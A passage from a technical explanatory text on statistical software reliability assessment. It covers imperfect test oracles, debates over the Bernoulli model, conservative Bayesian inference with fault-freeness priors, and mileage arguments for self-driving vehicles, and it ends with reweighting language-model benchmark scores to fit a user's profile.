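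Few assessors would believe in the worst case, but a test without failures can't rule it out. Testers can get better evidence by restarting the software before each demand if operators do the same in service, drawing the demands in random order, and checking that the difficult ones are included. The Klotz model links each test only to the one before, with the same strength throughout, so it can't represent a failure that recurs at fixed intervals or one that becomes more likely at certain times of year.

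### An oracle that misses failures

The effect of a faulty oracle depends on whether its mistakes are scattered or systematic. Testers can easily compensate for scattered mistakes by running more demands. If the oracle misses each failure independently with a probability of 10%, software with a pfd of 0.001 appears to fail on only 0.0009 of demands, so the test needs 5,115 clean demands instead of 4,603 for 99% confidence.

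Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the oracle is blind to every failure the software can produce, perhaps because both contain the same wrong formula. If h is the chance of such a blind oracle, software with pfd p passes n tests with probability:

h + (1 − h)(1 − p)ⁿ

With h = 0.01, p = 0.001 and n = 4,603, this is 2%, so the test supports only 98% confidence. The first term doesn't shrink as n grows, so no number of clean tests can support more than 99% confidence. Reaching 95% is still possible, but it takes 3,208 tests instead of 2,995.

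A Bayesian assessor faces a similar limit. If bad software has at least a 1% chance of passing however long the test runs, a clean test can reduce the odds that the software is bad by at most a factor of 100. An initial probability of 10% could fall no lower than about 0.11%.

In *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment*, Ammann, Brilliant and Knight (1992) also found that undetected failures make the usual confidence figure too optimistic. Testing can still support the very low failure probabilities that critical systems need, but arbitrarily high confidence requires very strong assumptions about how well the oracle detects failures. Ammann and colleagues considered those assumptions unlikely to hold in practice.

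Testers can measure an oracle's scattered mistakes by running deliberately broken versions of the software. If the oracle catches all 299 failures in such a test, the assessor can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of failures like them. The test is much less informative about an oracle that consistently misses one kind of failure, because the people who plant the faults may share the misunderstanding that caused the real fault.

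A second oracle helps only if its mistakes differ from the first's. If two oracles each have an independent 1% chance of being unable to detect failures, there is a 0.01% chance that neither can. If both rely on the same mistaken specification, the second adds almost nothing. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) model safety arguments and likewise expect doubt about the specification to increase doubt about the oracle.

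The best safeguard is a simple criterion for judging test results that does not depend on the software's own calculations. Bishop and Povyakalo point out that the required response is relatively easy to determine for reactor protection, because every simulated plant incident should end in a shutdown.

### Counters, leap days and clustered defects

Some engineers think these problems invalidate the statistics altogether. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) criticize the Bernoulli process, the model behind the bounds for demands. It treats each run as an independent trial with the same probability of success. They accept this assumption for a software interlock with no internal state, but consider it unwarranted for most programs and call the model's use for software failures "fundamentally flawed".

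Their simplest example is a program with a 16-bit counter that goes up by one on each run. The program works correctly 65,535 times, then fails on the next run, when the counter wraps round to zero. By the usual formula, those 65,535 correct runs support a pfd below 0.00007 with 99% confidence, even though the next run is certain to fail.

Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that Daniels and Tudor never define a trial. A trial needs a known starting state. If the software starts each run with whatever the last one left in memory, the runs are not independent and the model should not be applied. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *Letter to the Editor*, add that their 1997 guidelines already explained how to deal with state. Regular restarts or sampled internal states, the remedies given earlier for an overflowing counter, would also work here,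 so the example is an objection only to careless use of the method.

The leap-day example is harder to dismiss. A program that cannot handle 29 February starts running on 1 March 2016. By the end of 28 February 2020 it has run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and it fails the next day. Littlewood and Strigini call it a textbook mistake not to sample all the dates on which the software will be used. Testers can easily do this in a simulator. If they draw dates at random from a four-year cycle, a test of 4,603 demands has a 96% chance of including a leap day.

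A record of past service can't provide such a sample, because it contains no future dates. Ladkin accepts that past dates alone allow no useful conclusion about later ones. The method therefore fails for anyone who relies on service experience with date-dependent software. Engineers may be able to separate the part that uses the date and analyse it by other means.

Daniels and Tudor also argue that defects cluster. In a Fortran numerical library, about 80% of the components had no known defects, so a defect in one component suggests more nearby. Ladkin sees no connection between clustering and the Bernoulli model, and he is right for a fixed version of the software, because the pfd is the total probability of the demands that cause failure, wherever in the code their causes lie. Clustering matters more for growth models that assume independent faults, and for an assessor deciding how much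 to trust the software after a failure.

The objection about duration is stronger than Ladkin allows. Daniels and Tudor point out that a million copies running for an hour each do not show that any copy will run for two hours. Ladkin translates this into a million separate trials and finds the two experiments practically the same. That works if one trial covers everything that matters, but a program that slowly uses up its memory and crashes after 90 minutes would pass every one-hour run. Testers can solve this by making each trial as long as an uninterrupted period of service, but they then get far fewer trials from the same number of hours.

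Hidden features, such as the flight simulator in Excel 97, also make it unclear what the profile contains. A feature that users trigger by accident is an ordinary rare input with some probability, but records of normal use can't give the probability of a trigger that an attacker has planted and chooses when to use. Ladkin agrees that non-random triggers make modelling difficult.

The environment causes the most difficulty when the software depends on something nobody has identified. Ladkin retells how experimenters took a ship through an area of the North Sea where GPS signals were jammed, and its radar stopped working. The manufacturer said the radar did not use GPS, but one small component turned out to rely on GPS timing. A test on land with good reception could have run for years without revealing this, and a formula that adjusts for a changed profile would not have helped, because the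 profile did not include GPS reception. The statistics are meaningful only if developers have traced every input, including those of library functions written by others.

Daniels and Tudor instead recommend mathematical proof wherever feasible, backed by testing. (Tudor's company develops a verification tool.) They also cite nearly 30 years of experience with software developed to the aviation standard. In that time, nobody had attributed the loss of an aircraft in passenger service to such software failing to implement its requirements correctly. Software contributed to some accidents, including the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, but there it correctly implemented unsafe requirements. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the appeal to 30 years of experience is itself a statistical argument, and an imprecise one. A proper version would have to show how consistently past systems met their targets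 and that following the standard was the reason. The result would be a probability that the next system meets its target, which an assessor could combine with test results.

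## Combining test results with other evidence

Testing alone is rarely enough to show that software meets a demanding reliability target, so assessors also consider how the developers worked, what they proved about the code, and how similar products or earlier versions performed. At Sizewell B, the regulators accepted the protection software because of its production process and extensive static analysis, which examines code without running it. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues report in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that the statistical test came after the reactor had its licence.

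Other evidence, such as the development methods used, doesn't directly give a probability of failure on demand (pfd). Standards prescribe stricter methods for more critical software, but Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, see no scientific basis for claiming that a particular set of methods keeps the pfd below a particular threshold. A Bayesian assessor has to express the evidence as a prior, and choosing a formula for the prior because it is convenient may largely determine the result before testing starts.

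Two assessors who both say they know nothing about a program can start with very different priors. Suppose one uses a uniform prior for the pfd, while the other considers the pfd equally likely to fall in each tenfold range from 1 down to 10⁻¹⁴. Before testing, the first assessor gives a 0.01% probability that the pfd is below 0.0001, and the second gives 71%. After 1,000 tests without a failure, these probabilities rise to 9.5% and 93%. Bertolino and Strigini (1996) compare these two kinds of prior in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results* and conclude that ignorance has no unique definition. They find the second kind closer to how people usually reason about software.

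Expert judgement may not produce a better prior. Strigini and Povyakalo note that weather forecasters and bookmakers estimate probabilities well because they make predictions every day and soon learn the outcomes. A software expert sees few products and seldom learns the true pfd of a reliable one.

### Searching for the worst prior

Conservative Bayesian inference lets the assessor state a few beliefs instead of a full prior:

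1. State only the beliefs that the evidence can justify, such as 90% confidence that the pfd is at most 0.0001.
2. Consider every prior that agrees with those beliefs.
3. Update each prior with the test results.
4. Report the result least favourable to the software.

Nobody has to try the priors one by one, because the worst one usually has a simple shape that mathematicians can derive.

Bishop and colleagues published the method in 2011, prompted by an informal argument from the Sizewell B discussions. Engineers who were reasonably confident in a pfd of 10⁻⁴ proposed to claim only 10⁻³ and then treat that figure as certain. To find out when this is justified, Bishop and colleagues consider an assessor who has confidence 1 − x that the pfd is at most y, and no other beliefs. Before any testing, the worst prior puts probability 1 − x on a pfd of exactly y and probability x on a pfd of 1. The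 expected pfd is then:

y(1 − x) + x

The doubt x dominates this sum. To support an expected pfd of 10⁻³, the assessor would need 99.91% confidence that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴.

A few clean demands change this greatly, because they rule out software that always fails. The worst prior then puts the doubtful probability on some smaller pfd, z, and after n clean demands the expected pfd is:

(y(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + z(1 − z)ⁿx) / ((1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + (1 − z)ⁿx)

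The assessor uses the z that makes the expected pfd largest. This value is neither very large, because a very large z would probably have caused a failure in the test, nor very small, because a very small z adds little risk. With 99% confidence in a pfd of 0.0005, the worst-case expected pfd is 0.0105 before testing and 0.00057 after 50 clean demands. By the same formula, an assessor with 90% confidence in a pfd of 10⁻⁴ could use 10⁻³ as the expected pfd after 44 clean demands. This is a much weaker claim than a 99% confidence bound, and it depends heavily on the initial 90% confidence.

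This result can't fall below y, however long the test, because the worst prior puts all the favourable probability at y. Bishop and colleagues therefore let the assessor add a probability that the software has no faults. They think experts would find that easier to judge than a tiny pfd. An engineer might argue that a program is so simple, and its proof so thorough, that it probably has no faults. It is harder to argue that a program certainly has faults but almost never fails.

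### A worked case with 90% confidence in no faults

Strigini and Povyakalo use the probability that software is fault-free to predict how long it will run without a failure. They count a defect as a fault only if it would make the software violate its safety requirements in its intended use. Software without such faults has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of zero under any operational profile with the same range of demands and the same required responses. If an assessor is 90% confident that a program is fault-free, the program has at least a 90% chance of running for its whole lifetime without a dangerous failure.

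Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of avionics software that, if faulty, would fail on 1% of flights. Few people would accept that risk, even with 90% confidence that the software had no faults. Some evidence from testing or operation therefore has to limit how often faulty software could fail.

Suppose the software has handled k demands without a failure and has to handle k more. If it is faulty and has a pfd of q, it had a chance x = (1 − q)ᵏ of passing the first k demands and a chance x² of passing all 2k. For an assessor who was 90% confident of fault-freeness before the test, the chance of surviving the next k demands is:

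(0.9 + 0.1x²)/(0.9 + 0.1x)

The assessor doesn't know q, so uses the x between 0 and 1 that gives the lowest answer. The formula gives 100% at both ends of that range. If x is 1, the faults are too small to matter. If x is 0, any fault would have made the software fail the test, so passing it rules faults out. The lowest value is 97.4%, at x = 0.487, which corresponds to a pfd of 0.00072 for k = 1,000. Software with that pfd has a 49% chance of passing the first 1,000 demands and a 24% chance of passing all 2,000.

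An assessor who starts from ignorance would give the same software a 50% chance. Most of the difference comes from the 90%. If P is the initial confidence in fault-freeness, the worst-case chance of surviving k more demands is:

2√P/(1 + √P)

This table also gives the worst case for shorter and longer periods of use, with the result from ignorance for comparison.

| Initial confidence in no faults | Next k/10 demands | Next k demands | Next 10k demands |
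|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.96% | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| 50% | 97.4% | 82.8% | 59.6% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 48.1% | 15.7% |
| Ignorance (uniform prior) | 90.9% | 50% | 9.1% |

If the initial confidence P that the software is fault-free is high, the worst-case risk of a failure in the next k demands is about a quarter of the initial doubt. Halving the doubt from 10% to 5% therefore roughly halves the risk. If P is zero, the worst-case chance of surviving those demands is also zero. P must be at least 11% for that chance to reach the 50% obtained by assuming ignorance, so the ignorance result isn't cautious.

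The uniform prior is just as misleading for the faulty 10%, because it gives most weight to very bad software, which a short test almost rules out. After 1,000 clean demands, the risk of failure in the next 1,000 is one in 18,000 under this prior, but it could be as high as one in 38 under a different one.

All these figures assume independent tests, and the doubts about correlation described earlier would lower them.

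### Adding more beliefs

Early work on conservative Bayesian inference solved one combination of beliefs at a time. Salako and Muhammad published a general solution in November 2025. The assessor divides the possible pfds into any number of intervals and gives each a probability. After k clean demands, the worst prior for surviving m more puts the whole probability of each interval on a single point, as close as possible to a critical pfd, y*. Intervals below y* therefore contribute their upper ends and intervals above it their lower ends. The critical pfd and the worst-case chance of survival are linked by:

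worst-case chance = (1 − y*)ᵐ · (m + k)/k

In the worked case, m equals k, so the answer is twice x, or 2 × 0.487 = 0.974.

Adding justified beliefs usually makes the worst-case result less pessimistic. Suppose the assessor who is 90% confident that the software is fault-free can also justify a 9% probability that the pfd is above zero but at most 0.0001, leaving 1% for anything worse. After 1,000 demands without a failure, this extra belief raises the worst-case chance of surviving another 1,000 from 97.4% to 99.0%. As the assessor divides the possible pfd values into narrower intervals, the worst case approaches the ordinary Bayesian result for a full prior. The assessor can stop when the evidence no longer supports a finer division.

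The general solution also covers tests with failures. If the assessor is 90% confident that the software has no faults and has no other beliefs about it, a single failure reduces the worst-case chance of future success to zero. The failure proves that the software has a fault, and none of the assessor's stated beliefs limit how bad that fault is. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this fragility an advantage. When a product reputed to have no design faults fails because of one, operators normally withdraw it, and the old argument for its safety no longer applies.

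An assessor with beliefs about three intervals (0 to y₁, y₁ to y₂ and y₂ to 1) can regain some confidence after a failure. But however many successes follow, the worst-case chance of surviving m demands can't exceed (1 − y₂)ᵐ. If the requirement is a 99% chance of 46 failure-free demands, no amount of further testing is enough unless y₂ is below about 0.00022.

### Where the 90% could come from

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources of confidence that a program has no faults. The first is the record of similar products from the same organisation and process. If eight earlier products had all turned out to be fault-free, Laplace's rule would give the ninth a 9/10 probability of being fault-free too. The second is the proportion of faults that verification catches. Suppose the number of faults developers leave in programs of this kind follows a Poisson distribution with an average of two,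 and a proof exposes each fault with 95% probability. An average of 0.1 faults then remains, and the probability that none remain is e^(−0.1), or about 90%.

Both calculations need facts that nobody can know for certain. A product that has run for years without a failure may still contain a fault, so nobody can be sure that the eight earlier products were fault-free, or that every fault missed by a proof has been counted. The new product may differ from the old ones in an important way. A proof is also open to doubt, because the proving tool or the formal specification may be wrong. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) models both kinds of doubt.

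Strigini and Povyakalo address the uncertainty about past products by claiming a very small pfd instead of zero. If the assessor is 90% confident that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁶, the worst-case probability of completing 1,000 further demands without failure, after 1,000 without failure, is 97.3%, almost the same as with a pfd of zero. For a million further demands after a million without failure, it drops to 36%, because even software with a pfd of 10⁻⁶ would probably fail in that time. An assessor can therefore treat "almost fault-free" software as fault-free only for periods much shorter than the average time between failures at that pfd.

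Bertolino and Strigini think that a substantial probability of a program having no faults is implausible in many fields. They think it may be plausible for simple software developed under very strict quality control, including some safety-critical software.

### Testing the argument on aircraft software

In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) argue that confidence in fault-freeness explains how software certification already works in commercial aviation. The aviation standard DO-178C has 71 objectives for software at Level A, the most critical, and 26 at Level D. Certifiers don't expect the final checks to find faults, and would doubt the development process if the checks found any. Rushby and colleagues therefore suggest that meeting more objectives makes certifiers more confident that the software has no faults.

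An airliner type may make 100 million to a billion flights over its life, but perhaps only 1,000 test flights before certification. The worst-case chance of avoiding a software failure over that whole life is barely higher than the initial confidence that the software is fault-free. Rushby and colleagues argue that certifiers initially need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those flights go well, they provide evidence for confidence in a larger fleet over the next six months. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose introducing new systems in this way.

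If each period doubles the total number of flights, an assessor with 90% initial confidence can claim at least a 97.4% chance of getting through each period, given success so far. Starting from 1,000 test flights, 17 such periods bring the total to over 100 million. The risk accepted in the first period is at least as great as in later ones, but fewer passengers are exposed to it.

Rushby and colleagues proposed experiments to test whether realistic figures for fault-freeness would support this argument. Researchers could ask certifiers to imagine 100 systems that had met a particular group of DO-178C objectives and estimate how many would ever fail because of the kind of flaw those objectives address. They could also count how many real systems had never failed in that way while in use. In a further experiment, they would show certifiers the completed model and ask whether they found it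 plausible.

The certifiers' estimates would still be opinions, and the service records would omit faults that had not yet caused a failure. The aviation record that Daniels and Tudor cite is only partly suitable, because it counts lost aircraft and excludes software that correctly implemented unsafe requirements, which was faulty by Strigini and Povyakalo's definition.

### Objections to worst-case priors

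Nobody believes the worst-case prior, which in the worked case with k = 1,000 allows a pfd of only zero or 0.00072. The nonzero value also changes with the length of the test. Salako and Muhammad reply that the assessor's beliefs are the stated probabilities, and that the worst-case prior only shows how bad the result could be given those probabilities. Strigini and Povyakalo agree that an assessor with strong reasons for a particular prior should use it. Comparing its prediction with the worst case then shows how much the result depends on the choice of prior.

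An assessor can easily misuse the method by applying the worst-case prior for one claim to another. In the worked case, the prior that gives 97.4% also gives a 94.9% probability, after the test, that the software is fault-free. That second figure isn't conservative, because the probability would stay at 90% if the software's faults were so small that the test had almost no chance of revealing them. Reusing a worst case can also be too pessimistic. Raising 97.4% to the 17th power, for the 17 periods of airliner service, gives 64%, although the chance of surviving all of them is at least 90%. Each period has a different worst prior, and these priors can't all be true of the same software. The assessor therefore has to repeat the search for the worst prior for every claim.

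The most serious difficulty is that the probability of fault-freeness is a judgement. Lowering it from 90% to 50% raises the worst-case risk over the next k demands from 2.6% to 17%, and a test without failures can't show which figure was right. Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge that data on how well development methods work are not widely available, but think that organisations with good internal records may have enough. Salako and Muhammad suggest research into using ranges instead of exact probabilities. In the worked case, an assessor who could justify only a range of 80% to 95% would use 80%, giving a worst-case chance of survival of 94.4%.

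Stating such a figure makes the judgement behind it easier for others to challenge. A regulator who approves software because of how its developers worked is making the same judgement without a number. Some people still object to stating one. Strigini (2023) observed in a workshop talk that people may accept that "safe" means a low probability of accidents, yet feel uneasy about uncertainty in that probability.

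### From an old version to a new one

Daniels and Tudor would repeat the whole test for each new version. That seems wasteful if the old version has a long record and the change is small. Some regulators accept a comparison with an existing product. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval process for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe as before.

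Old data can still make a poor prior. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) points out that uncertainty about the effect of a change often outweighs the information from the old system. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, therefore ask the assessor for a separate probability that the new system's pfd is no higher than the old one's. They assume that both systems do the same job in the same environment. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, discuss the harder case of a product moving to a different environment, where the assessor must also consider the change in operational profile.

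The table gives the worst-case expected probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a new system after tests with no failures. The assessor is 90% confident that the new system is no worse than the old one, and 99% confident that the old system's pfd is at most 0.001.

| Confidence that the old system has no faults | 10 clean tests | 1,000 clean tests | 10,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 0.0051 | 0.00104 | 0.0010 |
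| 50% | 0.0047 | 0.00036 | 0.000037 |
| 95% | 0.0042 | 0.000061 | 0.0000061 |

In the first row, the estimate can't fall below 0.001, because the old system's pfd might be exactly 0.001 and the new one's the same. Confidence that the old system is fault-free removes this limit. If the assessor is 50% confident that the old system is fault-free and 90% confident that the new one is no worse, there is at least a 40% probability that both are true, in which case the new system is fault-free too.

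Correcting a fault also creates a new version. Suppose the assessor is 99% confident that a correction did no harm, and 99% confident that the uncorrected software had a pfd of at most 0.001. Before any testing of the corrected version, its worst-case expected pfd is 0.021, mostly because of the small chance that the correction was disastrous. This falls to 0.0017 after ten tests without a failure, and to 0.00101 after 1,000. Even a short series of tests therefore greatly reduces the risk from a very bad correction, but the assessor needs a much longer series to rule out a moderately bad correction.

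Littlewood and colleagues suggest a probability of at least 50% that a correction does no harm, since programmers succeed more often than they make matters worse. Extra safety checks around the old software could justify a higher probability. But even a more reliable component can make the whole system worse if its specification doesn't match what the system needs.

Littlewood and colleagues show that using the old system's pfd distribution as the prior for the new one is optimistic, even if the new system is certainly no worse. In one of their examples, the old system's pfd has a beta distribution with a = 0.9 and b = 900, which has a mean of about 0.001. After 10,000 failure-free tests of the new system, this prior gives an expected pfd of 0.000083, while the worst case is 0.000138. After 100,000 such tests, the worst case is about three times the expected pfd from this prior.

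The shortcut fails because an improvement can make a fault harder to detect. If the old system had a pfd of 0.01 and the new one had the same pfd, 10,000 tests would almost certainly expose the problem. If the developers had reduced the pfd to 0.00024, the new system would have a 9% chance of passing the same tests. The old distribution gives too little weight to this possibility, so tests without failures increase the assessor's confidence too quickly.

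## Applying both methods to self-driving vehicles and language models

A *disengagement* occurs when control of a self-driving vehicle on test passes back to the human driver supervising it. Disengagements are frequent enough for an assessor to fit a growth model to them, but deaths are so rare that the assessor has to treat driving as an operational test and count the miles without a death.

### A growth model fitted to disengagements

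California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report their disengagements every year. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied eight growth models to the reports from Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project. The reports covered 51 months and 528 disengagements but gave only monthly totals, so the researchers placed each month's disengagements at random points within that month's miles, and repeated this to see how much the placement affected the results.

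They then assessed the models' predictions using the u-plot, recalibration and the prequential likelihood ratio. The Goel-Okumoto model's predictions were too optimistic and the Littlewood-Verrall model's too pessimistic, while the Musa-Okumoto model had the best u-plot. Recalibration removed most of the bias and brought the predictions closer together. The best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. If the disengagement rate stays constant, a median of 7,500 miles means about nine disengagements in the next 100,000 miles.

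A growth model suits these data well because there are hundreds of events and the model predicts only the next one. Zhao and colleagues recommend the method for planning road tests, but not for deciding whether a vehicle is safe enough.

### Why fewer disengagements may not mean more safety

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain why disengagements are a poor measure of safety. Drivers sometimes take over needlessly, because the ride is uncomfortable or they doubt the vehicle can handle an unfamiliar situation. They also miss dangers that happen to pass without harm. As the vehicle improves, drivers may trust it more and watch it less closely.

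Suppose a vehicle gets into 100 dangerous situations per million miles and the driver catches 90 of them. An improved version gets into 60, but the driver trusts it more and catches only 45. Disengagements have halved and dangerous situations have fallen by 40%, but the number the driver misses has risen from 10 to 15. Publishing the disengagement rate also gives companies a reason to lower the rate instead of improving safety.

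Even with a perfect failure log, a growth model cannot show that the latest correction made the software less reliable until the software fails again.

Zhao and colleagues do think growth models could supply the prior for conservative Bayesian inference in a safety argument. Someone would first have to remove the needless takeovers from the log and add the missed dangers. Predictions the model makes with 99% confidence would also have to be right about 99% of the time. With 528 disengagements, an accurate model should be wrong about five times, which allows a rough check.

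### Counting miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance vehicles would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) gives the same figure. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

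Their calculation gives no credit for anything known before the road test. In both of their papers, Zhao and colleagues add such knowledge by conservative Bayesian inference. Their assessor has confidence θ that the death rate per mile is at most ε, the developers' goal. To claim with confidence c that the rate is below a less strict bound p, the number of miles without a death must be at least:

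n = ln(c(1 − θ)/((1 − c)θ))/(p − ε)

In their example, p is the human rate and ε is a hundredth of it. The table uses 95% confidence, and its middle row is calculated from the formula.

| Confidence before road testing that the goal is met | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

An assessor who is 50% confident that the goal is met needs almost exactly the RAND mileage. Raising that confidence to 90% reduces the required mileage by about 200 million miles, so the extra confidence needs strong support. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this support could come from a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, such as one that brings the vehicle to a safe stop, because developers can verify it by conventional means. They regard justifying such strong beliefs as an unsolved problem.

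By the same theorem, after a single death the assessor who started at 90% would need about 1.56 billion miles in total instead of 69 million. With a uniform prior, the total rises much less, from 275 million to about 435 million. This larger increase comes from the lowest death rate the assessor considers possible. The papers set it at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, to allow for events such as a tyre failing on a motorway. After a death, the worst prior puts the favourable 90% on exactly that rate, at which a death would be extremely unlikely. If the lowest rate were 10⁻¹² instead, the total would be about 920 million miles. An assessor who uses this method after a death therefore has to justify the lower limit as carefully as the 90%.

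The papers also compare the methods for a record with 43 deaths, listing 5 billion miles for RAND's method and 79 billion for conservative inference, but these figures support different claims. Driving 5 billion miles can show that vehicles are safer than human drivers if their true death rate is 20% lower. The 79 billion miles are needed to show that the rate is at least 20% lower, which takes 6.4 billion miles with a uniform prior.

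### The driverless record in 2026

Waymo reports about 271 million miles without a human driver in five American cities up to June 2026. It calculates that average human drivers covering the same distance in those cities would have had 55 more crashes with serious injuries or deaths. It reports this as a 95% reduction, which implies about three such crashes instead of 58. Airbags deployed in 82% fewer crashes, or about 78 instead of 435. If the count of three serious crashes varies only by chance, its 95% upper limit is 7.8, which makes the reduction in serious crashes at least 87%, provided that the estimate for human drivers is right.

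Researchers outside the company found a similar pattern in a smaller dataset. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, by IIHS, a research institute of American insurers, covers about 50 million miles. The vehicles had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of all kinds. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

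Such differences make it risky to apply the average to a new place, and Haensel and colleagues' pooled profile had the same difficulty with a second city. Analysts have also pointed out that the vehicles drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). A short record in one city adds little evidence by itself. For example, Waymo reports that its vehicles in Atlanta had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and that human drivers would have had about 1.2. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 30% chance of the same result.

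Waymo's total is now close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation. Even with no deaths, those miles would not complete the demonstration Kalra and Paddock described, because their rate for human drivers covers all American roads, not just mapped urban ones, and their calculation assumes the vehicle stays the same for the whole distance.

### What a software update does to the miles

Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week. For each kind of event, the table shows how long the software would have to run unchanged, without any such event, to demonstrate with 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers. The last two human rates are calculated from Waymo's comparison.

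| Event | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without an event | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | 69 weeks |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 3.5 weeks |
| Airbag deployment | 1.6 | 1.9 million | 3 days |

A version that runs for a month can therefore collect useful evidence about serious crashes from its own driving. If its serious-crash rate matches the fleet's so far, it has an 86% chance of completing 14 million miles without a serious crash. Similar evidence about deaths would take 16 months to collect, and no version is likely to stay unchanged that long.

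To use miles from an earlier version, the assessor again needs a separate probability that the new version is no worse. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the assessor is 90% confident that the old version meets the goal of a hundredth of the human death rate, and that version has driven 69 million miles without a death. The next table applies their formulas to the claim that the new version is at least as safe as human drivers.

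| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New miles needed, with the old record | New miles needed, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 69 million |
| 99% | 19 million | 79 million |
| 80% | 177 million | 194 million |

At 80% confidence in the update, the new version needs far more miles than the old one did, even though most of the evidence seems favourable. The assessor was 90% confident that the old version meets the goal but can be only 70% confident that the new one does, because the belief about the old version or the belief about the update could be wrong. Even a billion miles without a death on the old version would lower the requirement for the new one only to about 167 million miles, since experience with the old software cannot remove doubt about the update. With a much longer record on the old version, the requirement starts to rise again, because the worst case becomes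 an extremely safe old version followed by a bad update.

Zhao and colleagues consider one argument for treating the death rate as constant despite updates. If a separate safety subsystem prevents most accidents and stays the same, changes to the rest of the software may matter little. But an updated driving system makes different mistakes, and the subsystem may be worse at catching those.

### Scoring decisions instead of crashes

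A company can get far more evidence from each version by scoring individual decisions. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a safety monitor that either allows the driving system's next move or intervenes. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions with one version of the software in one kind of driving, such as dry daytime junctions with traffic lights. It intervenes needlessly twice and misses two needed interventions.

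The oracle is the difficult part. If the monitor allows a move, the next few seconds usually show whether the move was safe. But if it makes the car brake, a safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary, so somebody has to reconstruct from the log what would have happened otherwise, including how other drivers would have reacted.

The log must also record the type of each failure. Two missed dangers in 50,000 decisions give a 95% upper bound of about 0.013% on the probability of a miss. If the log records only that there were four failures, the number of misses could be anywhere from zero to four. Counting all four as misses raises the bound to 0.018%, but Salako and Muhammad find that even conservative use of such coarse logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions in a Bayesian assessment.

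### A benchmark score is closer to debug testing

Developers usually describe a language model by its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a scoring procedure. Zhao argues that benchmarks made of difficult tasks resemble debug testing more than operational testing. Their designers chose the tasks to expose weaknesses, not to match a particular user's requests. Other benchmarks aim to cover a representative range of tasks, but they do not measure how often a given user needs each kind. An assessor can reweight benchmark results to fit a user's profile, as with other debug tests, but only for the kinds of task the benchmark includes.

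The effect of the profile can be large. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, tested models on yes/no reading questions and on multiple-choice reading questions at high-school level. They list success rates of 90.9% on the yes/no questions and 55.2% on the multiple-choice questions for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 90% and 84% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table applies those rates to two imaginary users.

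| Model | Share of multiple-choice tasks | Probability of failure per task | Chance of ten tasks without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 12.7% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 41.2% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 10.6% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90% | 15.4% | 19% |

The two models are almost equally reliable for the first user, but their reliability differs greatly for the second. However, GPT-4o's score of 55.2% may be a mistake. It is the lowest of the four models' scores on that test, yet GPT-4o comes second in the paper's discussion of the same results. The calculation shows how a profile works but is weak evidence about GPT-4o itself.

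A user's profile has to include the wording of requests as well as their subject. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning altered the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. Suppose one kind of request makes up 10% of use, and the model always answers it correctly in the wording that testers chose. If a fifth of users phrase it in a way that makes the model fail half the time, the probability of failure rises by 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01, or one percentage point, and a test that uses only the testers' wording would not detect the increase.

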